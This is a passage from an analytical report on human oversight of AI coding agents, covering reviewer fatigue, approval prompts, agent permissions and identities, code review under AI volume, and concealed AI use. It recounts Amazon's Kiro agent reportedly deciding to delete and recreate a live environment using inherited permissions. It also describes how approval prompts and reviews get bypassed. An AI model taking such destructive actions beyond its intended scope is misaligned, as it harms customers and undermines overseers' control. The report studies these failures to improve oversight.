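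C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can review before she begins to tire. Each further request lowers her reliability by s, until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything for the first 25 requests. At 50 requests she is 25 over capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. At 65 it reaches 0.2 and stays there.

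Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day (these numbers are invented). If every action produces a prompt, the reviewer's reliability averages about 0.56, so she stops between five and six of the ten. Now suppose a filter sends her only 30 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones. Her reliability averages 0.99, and she stops nearly all eight, which is about two more than before, with 70 fewer prompts. This benefit depends on the filter passing on enough of the dangerous actions. If it passed on only five, she could stop five at most, slightly fewer than if she saw all 100 actions.

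Turan's own simulation uses 125 agent actions, labelled by hand and deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Fixed rules score the risk of the clear cases, a language model scores the ambiguous ones, and any action at or above a chosen threshold goes to the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64 per cent of the actions for review, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72 per cent for review, and 22 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 per cent when every action was sent.

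This simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The model also leaves out lunch breaks, after which a real person might recover, and days when a reviewer starts out performing badly. It is useful mainly for correcting the common belief that an extra prompt can do no harm.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the model also overestimates how well reviewers catch dangerous actions. The reviewer in Turan's model still stops 20 per cent of them at her worst, after 65 requests, whereas the testers in the experiment stopped about 17 per cent when they were fresh. If real reviewers start that low, removing needless prompts will not be enough to make them reliable, and the remaining prompts will also have to make the danger plain.

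Yan's study does not fit the model either. Nobody in it answered more than 18 prompts, well within a capacity of 25. The rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people deciding on everything but approved more overreach, so tiredness alone does not explain the results.

### Watching instead of approving

There is a more favourable way to read all this, and Anthropic itself put it forward six months before the article about reflexive clicking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with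 around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this view, a developer who turns prompts off may be overseeing the agent better than a beginner who approves every one. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

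The shift is plausible, and many good managers supervise people the same way. But the interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance than they first appear. A user who has switched off prompts can no longer use them to refuse actions, so some of her interruptions must replace refusals she would otherwise have made. A turn without prompts may also contain many more actions, in which case interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

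People interrupt for many reasons besides safety. Anthropic had its model sort the reasons, and the most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the trend, including harder tasks and a default setting that starts everyone on manual approval. Users who disliked the product have also presumably left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain are not a random sample of those who began.

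Even among experienced users, about 91 per cent of turns ran without an interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interpreted the same figures less favourably, with a subheading saying, in effect, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rates don't show how many of the uninterrupted turns somebody was watching.

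Anthropic also points out that software suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because people can test and compare code before they release it. A developer who sees the agent editing the wrong billing file can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent runs a script that issues a refund, the customer may already have the money by the time she interrupts. Her best chance to stop the refund is before the script runs. Although Anthropic is confident in the classifier, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

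## Access rights and logs when an agent acts as its user

If the coding agent has no permission to issue refunds, its script can't pay out the wrong amounts, whether or not the developer reads the prompt. This is the appeal of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. But companies often give employees more access than their work requires, and an agent that works under an employee's login has that extra access too.

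### Why people end up with too much access

When access is too narrow, a command fails and the developer has to stop work, find out which permission is missing, request it and wait. Access that is too broad causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so nobody complains about it, and people seldom give up permissions they have stopped using.

Narrow permissions also take work to write. S&P Global (2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that reads an application's code and drafts permissions from the operations it finds there, which should save developers some of the time they spend writing and debugging permissions by hand. The tool suits programs whose code fixes in advance what they will do, but an agent's steps depend on what it finds along the way. The developer with the billing bug therefore has to guess whether the agent will need the test database, the payment records or both,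 and it is easiest to grant access to both.

Even well-chosen permissions go out of date. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes medical residents who move to a new hospital service every 30 days. If a hospital limits each resident's access to her current service, it has to change that access every month, and she may be unable to open a former patient's record when a colleague consults her about the case.

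### A person's rights in a machine's hands

Employers grant access partly on trust. An experienced engineer may have permission to delete a live system because she occasionally needs to and her employer trusts her to know when not to. An agent running under her login has the same permission but may lack her judgement.

The agent also works much faster than its user. People send requests seconds or minutes apart, while agents send them in milliseconds, according to CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026). Issuing 300 refunds by hand at two minutes each would take the developer ten hours, and somebody would probably notice the wrong amounts before she finished. A script could issue them all in less time than she takes to check the first. A company can cap refunds per hour, but it may have seen no need to when only people issued them.

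*Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, as saying, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." When an agent runs as its user, often nobody chooses permissions for it, and it gets whatever access the company gave the employee for her job, perhaps years earlier.

Some employees give AI tools their logins directly. In Okta's survey, 16 per cent of workers said they had entered login credentials or passwords into an AI tool in the previous six months, as did over 20 per cent of those who used unapproved tools. The question covered chatbots as well as agents, so it doesn't show how often an agent then logged in as the employee.

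The payment system's log records the developer's name whether she or the agent issued a command, even if the company approved the agent. If the company kept an approved agent's session record, it may be able to match the log entry to that record by time. This is harder if the developer was working in the same system while the agent ran.

### Shared logins in hospitals

Hospitals had logs that named the wrong person long before agents existed. Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security experts, IT executives and IT staff. They saw entire units share one password for a medical device, which was taped to the device. At one hospital, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors meant to end a session when the user walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that nobody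 was logged out.

Most of these people were trying to save time or treat patients. One physician's dictation system timed out after five minutes, and he estimated that logging back in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. A large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on each death certificate, but the thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor, so that doctor signed all of them. Many certificates must therefore have carried a genuine thumbprint but the wrong doctor's name. Sharing credentials also helped dishonest staff hide their actions, including a technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports.

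Koppel and colleagues call such workarounds the norm but don't count them. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues tried to count them in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, using a four-question online survey of Hebrew-speaking medical staff that ran through 2014. They asked respondents whether a colleague had ever shared a login with them, because asking whether they had shared their own might suggest guilt. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6 per cent) said yes, including all 45 residents but only 38 of the 66 nurses.

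Roughly one in eight of the about 2,500 people who saw the survey answered it, and those with an experience to report were probably more likely to. A senior physician who said yes could also have been remembering her internship. The figure is good evidence that sharing was common, but it doesn't show how common it was at any one time. People may also be less candid in person. In the hospital interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most people denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened.

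The reasons respondents gave Hassidim and colleagues suggest slow administration more than carelessness. Among interns, 83 per cent said they had needed the system for their duties but had no account, and 69 per cent said their permissions were too narrow for the job, compared with 33 and 24 per cent of other respondents. Hassidim and colleagues suggest letting junior staff take a single action with full rights while the system notifies a senior physician or security officer. The action would then at least appear under the right name.

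A physician who lends her password is breaking a rule, but a developer who runs an agent under her own account may only be using it as its maker designed it. The developer also gave the agent its task, so it makes some sense for the log to name her, but the log doesn't show which actions she chose. If an intern borrows a login, the hospital can ask him why he opened a record, whereas someone investigating an agent's actions has to work from the session record, if there is one.

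### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved, and Amazon published an unusually sharp rebuttal. The rebuttal makes the two accounts seem further apart than they are.

According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. In its published reply, Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and did not address the deletion. It attributed the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on).

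Amazon accepts that an AI tool, Kiro, was involved, but called this a "coincidence". It also accepts that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If both accounts are right, the engineer's role gave too much access and Kiro inherited it. Neither account suggests that anyone had widened the role to get round a control, and a misconfiguration is normally a mistake, so the case is not evidence of a deliberate workaround.

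The main dispute is over the cause. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But on the newspaper's account, the damage required both the excessive access and the plan that Kiro produced, so both were causes.

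Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but Amazon published no figures, and a company can make that comparison only if its records separate agents' actions from people's.

By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, so either someone approved the deletion or a setting such as an allow rule let it through. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which makes a setting the more likely explanation but doesn't settle it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions Amazon's usage target for Kiro but reports no link between the target and the outage.

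According to the *Financial Times*, a second person would normally have had to approve such changes, but the engineers didn't need approval in this case. Amazon's reply leaves the earlier rule unclear because it lists mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, among the safeguards Amazon added afterwards. Review may have been customary before then but not compulsory everywhere, or the misconfigured role may have let the engineers skip it. The Decoder thinks the timing of the new safeguards fits poorly with Amazon's explanation. Adding peer review suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in its controls as well as one person's mistake, but it doesn't show that the AI was at fault, since peer review is a natural response to an access error.

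The other dispute seems to be about which part of Amazon a second incident happened in. The newspaper reported an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon later explained another incident in much the same way, blaming systems that let a user error "have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). Least privilege is meant to prevent this, whether a person or an agent makes the error.

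### Giving the agent its own identity

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity, with credentials and permissions separate from the employee's. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* contrasts this with applications "masquerading as users".

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced a broader version, IAM (identity and access management) for agents. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes a preview in which AWS checks a running program against a template of what it should look like, then issues it its own credential. One type of credential lasts at most an hour. Another lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to one hour. Previously, several programs often shared one role, so a break-in at one exposed the rest.

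For the billing bug, the company could give the agent its own identity that can edit code and read a test database but can't issue refunds, while the developer keeps her access to the payment system. The log would show which commands came from the agent. If the agent misbehaved, the security team could revoke its access without locking her out.

Websites where patients manage their own care offer a close parallel to agents that act as their users. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* explains that when a relative logs in as the patient, clinicians can't tell whether they are dealing with the patient or the relative. If the relative has a separate login, clinicians can tell the two apart, and the patient can withdraw the relative's access later.

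A separate identity doesn't narrow an agent's permissions, however. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) warns that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows. AWS's stated principle is that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. That upper limit is generous, since an agent with its own name and a copy of the engineer's role would satisfy it and could still have deleted the Cost Explorer environment. Short-lived credentials would not have helped either, because they mainly limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, and an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

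The log also would not show how carefully the developer supervised the agent. It could distinguish her actions from the agent's, but it could not show whether she read a prompt before clicking through it.

No good count exists of how many companies give agents separate identities. The nearest figure is from Okta, which reports that 34 per cent of executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents and bots as to human staff. That doesn't show whether agents have their own identities, since a company could apply the same controls to agents running on employees' logins, or different controls to agents with separate identities. Okta concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents, but this doesn't follow, because some may apply the same controls most of the time, or stricter ones.

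Standards are also unsettled. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept paper on applying identity standards to agents, as groundwork for a possible project (NIST, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In a later post, NIST observed that many of the problems with agents' identities have troubled identity management for decades.

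People avoid the proper route when it is too much trouble. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes official procedures for sharing access that are so limited or onerous that patients and their helpers bypass them. Similarly, a developer who has to wait two weeks for an agent identity will be tempted to run the agent under her own login, which is already on the machine.

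## Human review of agents' work and undisclosed AI use

Once the agent has finished the billing fix, the developer sends it to a colleague for review. Software teams usually do this with a pull request, which lets other people comment on a proposed change, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers see the whole result rather than the single action covered by an approval prompt. Pull requests also record who commented and how long the review took, which is why much of the measured evidence on human review comes from software.

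### What a reviewer needs

The colleague who reviews a change needs time to read it. When people wrote every line, writing a change usually took longer than reading it, which limited how much a team could send its reviewers. Agents remove that limit. If the reviewer now receives ten changes a day instead of five, he must read faster, give up more of his own work or leave some changes unread.

The reviewer also needs to know the code. To judge the billing fix, he has to know that the bank can take the money but be slow to confirm it. He would normally ask the author about anything unclear, but the developer may be unable to explain lines that her agent wrote. Few people ever understood all of a large program, but each part used to have a human author. On the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, Claude writes roughly 90 per cent of the code and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it,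 according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

Reviewers must also be able to reject work. Most systems let them, but a rejection delays a colleague's work and, if the company counts merged changes, lowers that colleague's count.

Finally, reviewers benefit from knowing that an agent did the work, because people read code partly by guessing what its author had in mind. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), a game developer explained that there was probably a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but that the same complexity would look suspicious in AI-written code. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a person wrote the code may give it the benefit of the doubt.

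### One company's reviewers

The best record of reviewers under pressure comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90 per cent carried the company's label for AI-authored work. Total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

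The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

| Human review | Share before | Share at the end | Of 100 before | Of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
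| Without a written comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. This pattern is broadly consistent with people having a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

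Where management had decided that a machine could check a change, the missing human review was part of the intended oversight, not a workaround or a failure. The company had expanded AI review from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests, and towards the end it began approving some changes automatically. The silent approvals are harder to interpret, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

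He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the idea that the company was shipping obviously broken code. But people undo only the faults they notice, and neither measure covers outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

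Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI work than with other work. He and colleagues compared pull requests with and without an AI label by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target came in, the labelled ones drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. They were just as likely to get a human review. The shortage of attention apparently affected all work, including the little that people still wrote by hand.

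### Fast merges in open source

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in more than 2,000 popular open-source projects. When a person had worked with an AI agent and submitted the change under their own name, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests had no comment or review from anyone else. The figure was 19.8 per cent for people working without a known agent, and under 2 per cent for changes submitted from an agent's own account.

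Newcomers received the least review, although projects normally check their work closely. Among contributors with no earlier code in a project, 87 per cent of merged AI-assisted changes had no outside review. Merging took just over four hours on average, compared with more than three and a half days for similar contributors with no known use of an agent.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Gao and colleagues measured each person's earlier code just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a "newcomer" may have been an established member by the time of a later change, perhaps one who could merge her own work. Only 1,797 people submitted the AI-assisted changes, against about 24,000 for the others, so the habits of a few prolific users could strongly affect the results. The human-only group included every change submitted by a person and not identified as agent work in the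 researchers' source, so it would include any change whose author had hidden an agent's help.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than those from humans. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review.

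These findings are compatible, because the average number of comments can be well above zero even when many changes get none. If nine changes get no comments and the tenth gets 40, the average is four. Comments also serve different purposes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes earlier research in which people who commented on agents' pull requests were often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently. Someone could comment "Now add a test" without having read the fix.

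### Good work, simple tasks or inattention

Light review is sometimes appropriate, as when a change only corrects a spelling mistake. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave agents mostly easy tasks, though they did not test this. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* offers the same explanation for Codex, whose pull requests merged fastest and drew the fewest comments of the five agents.

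Reviewers may also be relying on who submitted the code instead of on the code itself. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, examined 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter had the most influence on whether a change was merged, for both human and agent work. Trusting a colleague with a good record saves time and is usually reasonable, but a record she earned with code she wrote herself is weaker evidence about code that her agent wrote and she skimmed.

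The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied checked an agent's work more or less closely depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and the time they had. Of these, only a lack of time gives no reason to think the work is sound. It looks like the main cause of lighter review at the company that He and colleagues studied, because the number of comments per reviewer hardly changed as the workload increased. In the open-source data, easy tasks and authors who merged their own changes could account for much of the difference. None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed, so none can show how much of the lighter review was inattention. In the hospitals described earlier, a second nurse sometimes confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it, and the record would have looked normal.

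Outside software, the person who receives AI-assisted work often becomes its reviewer without agreeing to. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that somebody else has to sort out. They estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month, only about 2 per cent of a full-time job, on work that the sender had avoided.

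### Reading code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers might examine code more closely if they knew it came from AI. Khojah and colleagues tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written the original code before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet common. The researchers added some faults and labeled certain sections as the output of an invented AI tool. Each of these sections was labeled for some participants but not others, so any difference had to come from the label or from chance.

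Participants looked longer at the labelled code. On one 25-line section they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60 per cent, while on very short pieces the label made little difference. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length whether or not the code was labelled. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

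That conclusion may be a little harsh, since someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults, so the experiment can't settle this. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, a useful check that reviewers can't make when the use of an agent is undisclosed.

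Disclosing AI use can also make reviewers less careful, depending on what they already believe about AI. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code, expecting fewer logical errors in it, and paid it little attention unless there was time to spare.

### The sign-off rule reported at Amazon

A company could require a more experienced reviewer whenever AI has helped with the work. Amazon appeared to do this in March 2026, after its shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in one of four serious incidents within a week. The *Financial Times*, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported on a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica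 gave the same rule in its headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, thereby denying that it had an older requirement either. The note may have contained a proposal that Amazon dropped, or the newspaper may have misread it. Either way, there is no good evidence that the rule ever took effect, so there is none about how engineers responded to it.

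Amazon tightened code review during a 90-day "code safety reset", according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report based on internal documents. Engineers working on 335 critical systems had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. As NDTV describes it, this requirement depended on which system an engineer was changing.

The dispute about the outages also shows how hard it would be to tell which changes the reported rule covered. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That was an AI-assisted change on a broad reading, but an engineer who asked a question and then did the work herself could honestly have thought otherwise. The managers' account also changed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon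 puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the *Financial Times*'s report that a document prepared for the meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake.

A rule like the reported one has a sensible aim. Senior engineers are more likely to know about the slow bank, and a second person might catch what the author never read. But reviewing would take up much of their time. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 40 AI-authored pull requests per developer each month (90 per cent of 44). A senior engineer signing off for five developers at that rate would face 200 a month, or about ten every working day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take two and a half hours a day, and she would soon be tempted to approve them without comment.

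### What it costs to declare AI use

A sign-off rule that applies only to declared AI use also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sign-off delays a change by four hours and that her manager has a 2 per cent chance of discovering an undeclared agent. If discovered, she would lose the equivalent of 50 hours in explanations and lost goodwill. She would then lose an average of one hour by concealing the agent and four by declaring it. The chance of discovery would have to reach 8 per cent before the two were equal.

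Most people do not calculate probabilities when deciding whether to be honest, and declaring AI use has advantages too. If the refund script fails, a developer who obtained sign-off shares the blame with someone senior. But getting sign-off causes a delay every time, and failures are rare. The fire officers who recorded arson as spontaneous combustion faced a similar choice, because recording arson would have involved them with the police.

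Besides causing delay, admitting to AI use may make colleagues think less of a person. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which people perceived AI users as less competent and less motivated. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites further evidence that disclosure reduces trust, and observes that senders are penalized for giving information that recipients need.

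The penalty seems to depend on who is judging. An earlier study of code reviewers by Gai and colleagues found a penalty overall, but practically none among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). Only 41 per cent of the people in that study had adopted it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) looked for the penalty among people for whom AI was an ordinary part of work, and detected none. Its estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found. The 2026 study disclosed AI use in a note attached to the code, which is much milder than a rule that brings in a senior engineer.

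Junior staff may have the most to lose from declaring AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites evidence that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for apparent AI use, while experienced workers can sometimes present it as sophistication. The rule reported at Amazon would have required declarations only from junior and mid-level engineers, the people they could hurt most, though the stigma might be slight in a company where nearly everyone uses AI.

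*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment outside software, measured how workers behave when they expect such a penalty. They relied less on AI when a human resources manager evaluating them could see how much they had used it. Some of them later took the manager's role and ranked 20 real workers, knowing each one's accuracy and AI use in a first job. They earned money for predicting correct answers in a second job, and they still marked down those who had relied more on AI. Having been evaluated themselves did not make them more lenient. The lower rankings need not have reflected prejudice, since heavy reliance on AI might predict weaker work.

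Those workers could not hide their AI use, so they cut it. Engineers under a sign-off rule might do the same, and a company worried about outages might welcome that. When people can hide their AI use, some do. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) reports workplace interviews in which hiding AI use was one way people managed the stigma attached to it. One data analyst had assumed that only junior colleagues like him used AI, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. Freelancers have another reason to hide it, because their next job depends on clients' ratings. But some freelancers don't mention it because they assume that clients can tell, not because they want to hide it.

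These studies explain why people might hide AI use, and the survey of 48,000 people described earlier suggests that many do. None of them tests a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on a change when a developer declares AI use, so it is only an inference that such a rule would increase concealment. If it did, senior engineers would spend their time on changes from the more candid developers, while undeclared AI changes would go to an ordinary reviewer who believed a person had written them. The company would also record outages caused by undeclared agents as human error. If it instead required two reviews for every change to the payment system, the developer would face the same delay whether or not she mentioned the agent, so she would have one less reason to hide it.

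## How companies respond to workarounds

Requiring two reviews for every payment change would remove one reason to hide an agent, but it would slow down people who never used one. Every response to workarounds has some drawback of this kind. Suppose a security team discovers that half of its company's developers have saved an allow rule that lets their coding agents run any Python program without a permission prompt. The company could tolerate the rule, forbid it, adopt it as official practice, or redesign the control so developers no longer want the rule.

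| Response | What the company does about the Python rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Leaves it alone | Policy still requires prompts that no longer appear |
| Forbid | Removes the option to save it | Developers face every prompt again, and may click through them or switch to another agent |
| Absorb | Approves a narrower rule, such as one for running tests | Somebody has to decide what is safe and keep the rule up to date |
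| Redesign | Confines the agent, or has a second model check what it runs | Setup, upkeep and the new check's own mistakes |

### Tolerating

Managers often know about a workaround and do nothing. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (Röder et al., 2014) examines four such cases through 22 interviews in a hospital and in retail supply chains. Physicians copied patient records to USB sticks or emailed them to work at home, and ward staff shared a standard password intended for emergencies. Retailers ordered stock using their own forecasts instead of the official ones, and fashion companies collected product details from suppliers in spreadsheets instead of the standard tool. Management could have stopped all four; the hospital, for instance, had the technology to switch off every USB port.

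Röder and colleagues conclude that managers weigh what the organisation gains from a workaround against the trouble it could cause. The hospital got more work out of physicians who took records home. One interviewee described how a senior physician would object to closing the ports: "Then I won't see my family at all". Managers were less tolerant when the patient was famous, when a bad forecast could quickly hurt sales, or when someone might have broken the law. They were more tolerant when the software had weaknesses, because they could blame the system, or a slow IT department, for failing to prevent the workaround. A manager of developers could similarly praise her team's speed while knowing that it runs its agents in bypass mode, and later blame the product for offering the setting.

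This account of managers' reasoning is probably too simple. One hospital interviewee admitted having no authority to stop the chief of medicine from using the USB port, which suggests a lack of power more than a judgment about risk. Röder and colleagues also list life-critical treatment as a factor that makes managers less tolerant, but the person they quote on this said that staff sometimes need quick access to everything, which sounds like an argument for tolerance.

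Companies can also tolerate small breaches on purpose. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham made the case for this in 2008, when they interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that people will put up with only so much effort for their employer's benefit, a limit they called the compliance budget. Once the rules demand more than that, people start to ignore them unless they see some benefit for themselves.

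Suppose a developer will spend at most ten minutes a day on security chores. She answers 40 approval prompts and reads each for ten seconds, which takes six minutes and 40 seconds. The company then adds a five-minute daily form about her AI use, which puts her 100 seconds over her limit. She can get back to ten minutes by approving ten prompts unread. These numbers are invented, nobody has measured such a limit, and people surely don't track their time so exactly. But the idea explains how a minor rule can weaken an important one, even when employees obey the minor rule. A company might sensibly stop enforcing the form so that developers have the patience to read a refund request before approving it.

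The most direct figures on how common AI workarounds are come from a survey for Zapier, which sells software for automating work. The May 2026 survey covered 548 US directors, vice-presidents and top executives at companies that had at least 500 employees and used AI in core work. Of these, 52 per cent said that bypassing governance processes was widespread at their organisation, and another 27 per cent said it was concentrated in specific teams (Kutch, 2026, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*).

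These executives were describing other people's behaviour, and the figure is a share of executives, not employees. The 79 per cent could include both an executive who had heard of one team skipping a form and one whose whole company ignored the rules. The article also recommends Zapier's own product as the remedy, so the company has an interest in the result. The share was 81 to 82 per cent at companies with fewer than 5,000 employees and 64 per cent at larger ones. Kutch suspects that executives at the largest companies see less of what goes on. That is plausible, but larger companies may also have better controls, and the survey results can't show which explanation is right.

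The survey also suggests that some executives tolerate workarounds, though the article does not discuss this. Of the executives surveyed, 46 per cent said their organisation's current approach to checks and balances was appropriate and needed no changes. Since 79 per cent reported workarounds, at least a quarter of all the executives must have given both answers. Some may have judged the workarounds harmless, and for a reversible task like a password reset they could well be right. But if they leave the written policy unchanged, an auditor or a customer who relies on it will wrongly believe that the checks it describes still happen.

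### Forbidding

A ban is easy to announce and gives the company grounds to discipline people. It is much less clear how much bans reduce the use of AI tools and how much they lead employees to hide it. Canale and Soulis cite a model of employees who use personal AI accounts for work, from Bello and Hastings's *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), in which bans leave risk nearly unchanged.

Bello and Hastings place companies on five levels. At the lowest, the company has a written ban and nothing else. Higher levels add up to seven kinds of technical control, such as software that inspects data leaving a laptop, or a gateway that blocks particular websites. One of the model's measures is the share of AI risks against which the company can't enforce any protection:

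G = G₀ × (1 − 0.9 × c/7)

Bello and Hastings assume that when employees own the accounts, a company can enforce only a quarter of what the standard AI risk frameworks cover. If those frameworks covered every risk on paper, the gap at the lowest level (G₀) would be 0.75. The gap would fall to about 0.46 with three kinds of technical control in use (c = 3) and to 0.075 with all seven (c = 7).

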